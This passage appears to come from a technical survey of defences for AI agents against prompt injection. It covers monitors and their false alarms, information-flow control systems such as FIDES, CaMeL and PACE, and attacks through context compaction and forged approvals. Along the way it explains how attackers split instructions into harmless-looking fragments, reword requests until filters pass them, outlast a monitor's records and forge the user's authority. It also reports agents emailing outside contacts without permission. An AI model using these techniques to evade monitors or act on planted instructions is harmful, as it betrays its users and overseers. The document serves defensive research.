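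The results for single campaigns also show a high false-alarm rate. For the smallest campaign, the best classifier classified 94.7% of events correctly, but its F1 was only 0.063. Almost all the events in that comparison were harmless, so the classifier must have flagged about 5% of them. The weakest classifiers flagged about 16%. The overall F1 of 0.96 was possible because harmful events made up a large share of the test data.

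*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that searches for links between many accounts in real time. The paper tests the monitor on attacks hidden among many harmless coding sessions, which is closer to what a company would face.

### How many alerts are real

Pramod and colleagues avoided F1 because it depends on how common attacks are in the test, and real attacks are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains an attack, and a monitor catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions, the monitor would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and flag 9,999 harmless sessions. Only 95 of its 10,094 alerts would be real, or about 1 in 106. At five minutes per alert, staff would spend about 840 hours finding those 95 attacks.

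| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million sessions | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 1 in 1,054 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

The first row uses the false-alarm rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed, so a monitor with excellent results in their test could be useless for deciding which users to block.

A second check on the flagged sessions can help. If it also catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless sessions, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones remain. But two similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues combined a separate classifier with a check on the main model's internal numbers. They found that this pair's mistakes were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which is one reason the combination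 worked well.

The acceptable false alarm rate also depends on what happens after an alert. If the alarm is false, asking the user to confirm an email is a small nuisance, but closing an account or abandoning a long task is a serious mistake. Even so, users who have to confirm a hundred harmless emails for each bad one may stop reading the confirmation requests.

### What a refusal teaches an attacker

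An attacker can learn from a refusal that a request needs to change. In *FragBench*, an automated attacker revised its requests in response to a safety judge's verdicts and explanations. The share of requests that passed rose from about 60% to nearly 100% within ten rounds.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including several filters, against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Their results mean that a filter's detection rate on a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to how well it will stop a determined attacker.

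Users can predict a simulatable auditor's refusals, but predictability alone doesn't make an agent's filter safe. An attacker who can download the filter can predict all its decisions by running it, and can keep rewording a fragment until it passes.

An agent could instead decide as such an auditor does, by allowing for every possibility and not just the true one. It would refuse an action if any text that an outsider might have written could make the action harmful. For example, once an agent has read a stranger's email, it might refuse to send attachments to any address that the user hasn't personally approved. The decision doesn't depend on the email's wording, so an attacker gains nothing by changing it.

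The rule also shouldn't depend on private facts. Suppose a stranger asks for a file about a planned merger. If the agent replies "I can't share that" when the file exists and "I can't find it" when it doesn't, the stranger learns whether a merger is planned. The agent should give the same reply in both cases, preferably before it searches for the file.

Like a simulatable auditor, this rule blocks many harmless requests, such as a genuine customer's request to send a brochure to a colleague. It also depends on knowing which texts come from outsiders. *The Devil is in the Context* points out that some cases, such as malicious insiders and wrongly labelled sources, still require a classifier.

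### Several accounts, several senders

People who split a harmful request between several accounts can defeat a per-user monitor, just as database users who share answers can defeat an auditor. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) tests the limits of monitoring by keeping the visible traffic the same and changing only whether the accounts belong to one group that pools its answers or to unrelated people. A monitor that relies only on the traffic must treat both cases alike, so it either misses the group or flags the unrelated users. Stricter identity checks would help, but they reduce privacy and exclude some legitimate users.

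With planted fragments, the colluding parties are the senders. One attacker might write as a supplier, a job applicant and the owner of a website. The agent's owner has an advantage over a database auditor because all the fragments have to reach the same agent, so a single history for that agent covers them all, whoever sent them. If several agents share notes or pass work to each other, they need a shared history too.

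Attackers can also exploit a shared history. If an agent stops work after reading three suspicious documents from any source, an attacker can shut it down by sending three obviously suspicious emails.

### How long to keep the history

Brown and colleagues tested two ways of remembering a user's earlier requests. The simpler one kept up to about a hundred of the most recent requests. An attacker could defeat it by mixing in enough harmless questions to push the harmful ones out of the record.

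The other monitor scored every request separately and kept the 30 most suspicious, however old they were. A larger model then read these together and judged the user. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 but required one extra model call per request. With a small model trained for the task, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Large numbers of harmless questions still caused many more false alarms.

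A monitor that decides which fragments to keep by how suspicious each one looks on its own has the same weakness as a per-input filter. It discards the fragments that look most harmless, and a perfectly split instruction consists entirely of these. Keeping everything isn't enough either. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Josh Hills and others in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that only received more history missed it, while one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

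An agent's long-term memory creates another problem because it can outlast a monitor's records. Suppose a monitor deletes its records after 30 days, but the agent keeps its notes indefinitely. An attacker can plant one fragment in March, which the agent saves as a note, and another in June. The agent then has both fragments, but the monitor has a record of only one. *FragBench*'s detector has a similar limit because the links in its event graph expire after a set period to stop the graph from growing too large.

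The monitor's records therefore have to last at least as long as anything the agent remembers. The owner can keep the records longer or delete the agent's notes sooner. Keeping records longer means storing more of other people's emails and documents, which may conflict with privacy rules and gives thieves another target. Deleting notes sooner makes the agent forget things its user wanted it to remember. A third option is to save with each note a short record of which sources influenced it, so that the warning remains after the original text is gone.

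## Restricting actions by the origin of everything the agent has read

Information-flow control records sources for everything an agent reads, not just for its notes. Software outside the model labels each piece of text by its origin, carries the labels through every later step, and checks them before the agent acts. The software doesn't judge whether text looks malicious, so an attacker gains nothing by making each fragment look harmless. But it also blocks honest tasks that depend on text from outsiders, and much of the recent research tries to make some of those tasks possible again.

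### Labelling, combining and checking

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES. The method behind it has three steps:

1. Label every input. Each tool result gets a label for trust, either trusted or untrusted, and a label for secrecy, such as a list of the people who may read it. The user's request and the developer's instructions normally count as trusted.
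2. Combine the labels. Anything the model writes gets the least trusted label of any text in its context. Only people who may read every one of those texts may read the result.
3. Check before acting. Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with a rule for that tool, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Combining labels this way is deliberately pessimistic. Nobody can reliably trace which parts of a long context led a model to write a particular sentence, so the software assumes all of them did.

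Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates secrecy labels with an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't allowed to know them yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. Once the agent has read both, Alex is the only person on both lists, so the agent can't send Marco a reply without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, he would be on both lists and the agent could send the reply.

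This check doesn't solve the aggregation problem. If Marco is on the lists of permitted readers for both the salary table with start dates and the staff newsletter, the check lets the agent send him a summary that matches names to salaries.

### Two fragments and a budget

Trust labels do better against planted fragments. In a two-fragment version of the meeting-papers attack, the user wants the papers sent to everyone attending. A supplier's document says that meeting papers include the current budget, and an email gives the address of an outside archive that keeps copies of the papers. The agent may send files only while its context is trusted.

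| Step | What enters the context | Its label | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | Trusted | Trusted |
| 2 | The list of attendees, from the company calendar | Trusted | Trusted |
| 3 | The supplier's document | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 4 | The email about the archive | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 5 | The agent's call to send the budget to the archive | Untrusted | The program blocks the call |

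Trusted input has the label 0 and untrusted input has the label 1. The label of a combination is the highest label among its parts, so after step 4 the context has the label max(0, 0, 1, 1) = 1. If the attacker had put the complete instruction in a single email, the label would have been max(0, 0, 1) = 1. Cutting the instruction into twenty pieces would add more ones and leave the maximum unchanged. The rule therefore works even when each fragment reveals nothing by itself, as with the two coins.

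Putting one fragment in a trusted source doesn't help the attacker either, because the other fragment still makes the context untrusted. The attacker needs every fragment to be labelled as trusted, and so has to look for sources that the software labels wrongly. Microsoft and GitHub, for example, label files from private code repositories as trusted, which would let through a malicious insider's text. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced an experimental release of FIDES, warns that unlabelled tools count as trusted.

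The drawback in this example is that the agent can't send any files from step 3 onwards, so it can't send the papers to the attendees.

### Keeping outside text away from the planner

FIDES partly avoids this drawback by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the tool calls. When a tool returns an email from a stranger, the software stores the text under a name and shows the model only the name. If the user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague on Slack, the model can tell the software to send the stored emails without reading them. The emails' contents are still untrusted, but they didn't influence the choice of tool or recipient.

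If the task requires a summary, a second model reads the emails and stores its summary under another name. This quarantined model has no tools, so planted text can distort the summary but can't trigger a tool call. If the main model needs information from the emails, it can send the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of influence, and the owner's policy may allow even a consequential action to depend on it.

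However, many such answers could add up, since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. Under Costa and colleagues' definition, combining two yes-or-no answers gives another yes-or-no label, so the labels don't show how many bits have accumulated. A policy that accepts each answer because it carries little information would have the same weakness as a database that checks each query by itself.

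Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, where it stopped every attack when given suitable policies. Under the same checks, it completed 8% more tasks than an agent that didn't hide text when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more when both ran on OpenAI's o1. With the checks turned off, FIDES did 6.3% worse than the other agent, so hiding text lowers performance by itself.

Its formal guarantee covers information that a tool call passes on directly, but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes or in what order. Preventing that kind of leak would require forbidding almost every public action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues thought too restrictive.

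CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. It turns the user's request into a program and records the source of every value the program handles (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, *ROPE*, 2026). An email can supply a value to the program but can't add a step. In the meeting example, the program would find the papers and send them to the attendees. No step would involve an archive, so the email about one would have no effect.

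A plan made in advance doesn't suit tasks in which each step depends on what the agent has just found. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL and their own system on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer collection with more tasks of that kind. They used three models from 2026, including GPT-5.6-Luna. The table gives the range across the models, and the attack columns show the most successful group of attacks for each model.

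| Defence | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48–100% | 63–76% | 20–33% | 63–75% |
| CaMeL | 0.3–36% | 35–60% | 0–5.5% | 0–3.8% |
| PACE | 0–8.1% | 60–75% | 0–0.1% | 61–74% |

CaMeL completed almost none of the AgentDyn tasks, which fits the limits of planning in advance. The attack success rates are harder to interpret. The 100% rate is for GPT-5.6-Luna without a defence, but *Divide and Inject* found the same model highly resistant. It is also unclear why a system designed to block planted steps would let through more than a quarter of the attacks on two of the models. In WASP, a set of web tasks, FIDES did worse than no defence, with attack success rates of 24 to 40% compared with 5 to 19%. This suggests that the policies used in the comparison didn't suit the test,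 because FIDES can only enforce the policies it is given.

### Permissions that come from the request

PACE makes two checks immediately before each tool call. A path check follows the recorded origins of the data and proposes to block a risky call if untrusted or protected data could have influenced it. An authority check tests whether the user's request covers the operation, the recipient, the amount and other details. Text from outside can't expand what the request authorizes. In the meeting example, the request covers sending papers to the attendees but not to an archive.

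Li and colleagues tested the two checks separately on 1,167 cases, using the open model Qwen-3.8-27B.

| Checks in use | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Authority check | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
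| Complete PACE | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The authority check gave nearly all of the protection and reduced task completion much less than tracking origins did. PACE still halved the number of AgentDyn tasks completed in this sample, although it lowered the completion rate by no more than three percentage points on any of the full collections.

The version of PACE with a proved guarantee is also stricter than the one in these tests. The proofs require the final call to satisfy both checks, but the tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the authority check approves it. In a test with an attacker who adapted to the defence, none of 30 attacks succeeded against PACE, compared with 21 of 30 against the undefended agent. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

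CapScope, introduced in *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026), uses permissions without tracking the origin of each value. It is designed for coding agents that divide a job among several sub-agents. Before the agent opens any file, a model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the job will need. Software outside the model fixes the permissions for those files and commands, and gives each sub-agent only the permissions it needs.

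In their example, an attacker plants a message in a program's test results, instructing the agent to replace a signing key with the attacker's own. The sub-agent that runs the tests reads this message but can't replace the key, because it has no permission to edit the program. It might still repeat the false message in its report, and another sub-agent that can edit the program might then act on it.

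Across five repair tasks, the planted action ran in 3 of 75 trials with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 under three less strict arrangements. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, nearly as many as the 68 to 72 completed under the other arrangements. But five tasks are too few to show how often the predicted permissions would be too narrow in ordinary work.

Developers have to add checks of this kind themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the details of each call are allowed. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the shop's income to an attacker's account. A program that compared the account with the owner's list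 blocked the same call.

### Labels that spread until little is allowed

Once one untrusted item enters the context, FIDES treats everything that follows as untrusted unless the developer removes or hides the item. If each tool result has a 10% chance of containing outside text, only 12% of sessions (0.9²⁰) are still trusted after 20 results. At the extreme, the path check by itself prevented every attack on AgentDyn by preventing every task.

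Database designers had a similar problem with over-classification. For example, raising the label on a table of visits to hide a project's sponsor would have stopped the travel office from working. The problem is easier to fix in an agent because its owner can start a new session with an empty context, whereas a database keeps its high labels until somebody lowers them.

Labeling each field of a tool result separately also helps, because an order number from the company's own system can stay trusted even when the customer's message beside it is not. Costa and colleagues also describe a method by Siddiqui and others that looks for the messages that influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer doesn't need to take the labels of the messages left out, but the method uses more computation.

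Another remedy is to ask the user to approve a blocked call. Microsoft says approvals in the released version of FIDES are coarse because they don't show the user all the label information behind a block. In the meeting example, the user might see a request to send the budget to an archive, remember the email that mentioned the archive, and approve. A better message would show that the address appeared in an email from someone outside the company.

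An approval should also cover only the call the user has seen. The monitor in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* withdraws tools and can return them after a trusted input. If the user's "yes" returned the file-sending tool for the rest of the session, the planted fragments still in the context could lead the agent to use it again.

### Permitted reads and permitted writes

CapScope doesn't protect secrets, and Bouras and colleagues warn that a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data. An agent that may read a customer list and edit a public web page can copy the list to the page without making a forbidden call. Information-flow control can prevent this because the list's label stays attached to the data, but the label must remain attached when the agent stores the data. If the agent saves the list in an ordinary file and the software labels that file as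 public when the agent next opens it, the agent can publish the list. Brewer and Nash restricted writing for the same reason, to stop analysts from passing secrets through a third company's files.

Microsoft's example of FIDES shows how a policy can block one attack and allow another. An agent reads a public bug report in which an attacker has planted an instruction to publish a file of passwords. The agent may open the file, but its context then counts as private, so FIDES stops it from posting a public comment. The rule for the comment tool in this example checks only secrecy, so the attacker could still dictate a public comment that contained no secrets, such as false advice to users.

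A permitted write can also change what the system permits next. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a case in which text planted in a program's source code makes an agent change a setting and then run a command that the monitor would otherwise have denied. An agent therefore must not be able to change the settings that control its permissions.

An agent can leak private information without copying it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack in which someone shares a page of true and invented facts about a person and asks that person's agent to tidy it. The agent deletes the invented facts but refuses to delete the true ones, so the attacker learns which facts are true. In another of the paper's attacks, the request arrives through one channel and the agent discloses the secret through a different one, so a consent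 check that follows a single conversation doesn't connect the request to the disclosure.

The FlowSeal defence attaches a label to each private record and checks every attempt to write or share, whichever conversation prompted it. Against eight attacks, it kept leak rates between 0 and 3.3%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. FlowSeal still relies on a language model to decide whether proposed text reveals a protected record, but that model works separately from the conversation the attacker controls.

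### Labels lost in summaries

When a session approaches the limit of what a model can read at once, many agents replace the earlier conversation with a summary. Developers call this compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user.

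This is dangerous for systems that derive permissions from the user's latest message, such as the researchers' version of Progent. In one of their examples, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. A transaction record contains a planted instruction to pay the attacker, but Progent blocks the payment because the user didn't request one. The agent then summarises the session and lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as a new user request and allows the payment.

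Progent's response depended on where the software put the summary. When the summary appeared as a user message, Progent granted new permissions in 21 of 30 banking cases and named the attacker's account in 16. When the researchers supplied the same summaries as tool results, which they could do in 28 cases, the permissions never changed.

When leading models wrote summaries, they often marked planted instructions as suspicious but rarely did so for plain statements. In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked the agent to pay the rent, and a planted notice gave a different number without telling the agent to do anything. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another, while permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it. The fragments in the meeting example are also plain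 statements, so a summary might well repeat them without a warning.

Fei and colleagues proved that better summaries can't fully solve this. Suppose a system receives only text, with no record of who wrote each part. Its acceptance rate for genuine records can exceed its rate for forged ones by at most the statistical difference between the two kinds of text. If that difference is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If an attacker perfectly copies the style and typical values of genuine records, the system must accept both equally often.

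They therefore keep the user's messages outside the summary. The software attaches a cryptographic code to each message when it arrives and later gives the permission system only those messages, complete and in order. The agent still reads the summary. If a message is missing or changed, the agent gets no permissions, so an attacker may be able to stop the agent from working but can't choose its permissions. None of the attacks succeeded in 40 test sessions. The method doesn't help when the user leaves a detail to a document, as in "pay whatever account the landlord's notice gives", unless the system can verify who wrote the notice.

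Information can also lose its origin label when it is repeated. An attacker's address may first appear in a planted email, then in a search result, then in a draft that the agent wrote, until it looks like an established fact. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents a system that records where a suggested action or detail first came from and never treats later repetition as permission. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.63% of cases in its four main tests.

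FIDES would label the summary of a partly untrusted session as untrusted, which avoids the false promotion but restricts the agent for the rest of the task. Microsoft is considering letting labels weaken after a compaction. The Progent results are a reason for caution, because the rent payment went wrong even though the summary contained no instruction from the attacker.

### When the approval might be genuine

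In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that separating instructions from data doesn't address the main difficulty. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. Even without a hidden instruction, the email is dangerous if the approval is false. The agent will pay impostors if it believes such claims, but it will refuse genuine refunds if it ignores every claim from outside.

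Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether it is right to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms people share it. They ask the same five questions about an agent's actions. An attacker can succeed by giving a false answer to one of them, such as a forged approval, that would justify the action if it were true.

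One test of existing filters used 4,200 pairs of emails written to differ in only one clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to reply. In the other, the sender said only that an automatic reply would be fine. Meta's Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.43 at telling the two versions apart, and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

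The test was hard because the filters saw only the email and not the user's request. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the filters find the attacks their developers trained them on, but they show that a filter of this kind can't recognise a false claim of authority from its wording.

Agents that could see the user's request also failed. In 150 scenarios, an attacking model wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. The attacker could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. Its most common trick was to quote an earlier message supposedly from the user. The best emails also worked without changes on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

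Some failures occurred without an attacker. When an email thread contained one request the user had authorised and one the user had not, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outside contact without permission in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Explicitly stating that outside messages needed the user's approval reduced these rates to 12%, 0% and 0%.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then argue that no fixed policy can prevent all such attacks without also blocking some legitimate actions. They give the general case informally and prove a narrower version. An agent may have exactly the same information in two situations, even after making every check it can, although the approval is genuine in one and forged by an attacker in the other. The agent can't tell them apart, so it must act with the same probability *p* in both. It then carries out the forged request with probability *p* and refuses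 the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1. For example, an agent that acts on 5% of the forgeries must refuse 95% of the genuine requests that look the same.

Whether such pairs of situations exist depends on what the agent can verify, so the proof doesn't show that they always do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect these pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, and point out that each verification method covers only some of the claims an attacker might make.

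### Protecting a few severe actions

Information-flow control is still subject to this trade-off, but it lets the owner choose a different balance for each action. For a severe action, the owner can set *p* to 0 whenever the approval comes from an untrusted source. The attacker then can't succeed with a more convincing story, but every genuine request of that kind has to wait for the user. If an agent handles 200 emails a day and three of them call for sending a file outside the company, the user has to answer three questions. Applying the same rule to every reply could mean 200 questions, which few people would read carefully.

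Such a rule is justified for actions that can do serious damage and that honest outsiders seldom need to trigger, such as paying a new recipient, sending confidential files to a new address or changing who has access to an account. The objection still largely applies to ordinary replies.

Verification can reduce the number of questions. In ROPE, a system by Ma and colleagues, a model reads only the user's request and other trusted information, then decides which sources may supply each sensitive detail. If the user says to follow Alice's email, the software accepts a payment address only from a message that the mail system has confirmed is from Alice. It rejects an address that appears in a forged quotation from Alice in somebody else's email. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. The agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, 46.7% with no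 defence, and between 6.7% and 18.3% with three other defences. ROPE relies on the security of the confirmed source, so it would also accept an address from someone who had broken into Alice's account.

Even a strict payment rule has to be precise. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* examines an AgentDojo task in which an attacker plants a line in a bill to make the agent pay the attacker as well. A list of permitted recipients stops that payment. It wouldn't stop an attack that made the agent pay a listed company twice, but a limit of one payment per bill would.

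Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a simpler way to protect severe actions. It says that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three abilities in any one session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Microsoft's policy for GitHub blocks much the same combination while the agent is working. An agent that has read both a stranger's comment and a private repository may not post in public, but an agent can still finish tasks that involve only one of these sources.

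Like the Chinese Wall, a rule of this kind can restrict an agent's later choices according to its earlier ones. The Rule of Two is easier to apply because it separates general powers and doesn't need the Chinese Wall's list of which companies compete. But it leaves gaps. If a public website doesn't count as a sensitive system, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can edit the website has only two of the properties. The rule therefore permits it, even though an attacker could use the agent to publish a false notice.

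Brewer and Nash's analysts could not forget an oil company's files after reading them, but an agent can forget what it has read by starting a new session. It can read strangers' emails in one session and private files in the next, provided the second session doesn't load notes from the first. A saved line from a stranger's email is still untrusted input, so a session that loads it already has one of its two permitted properties.
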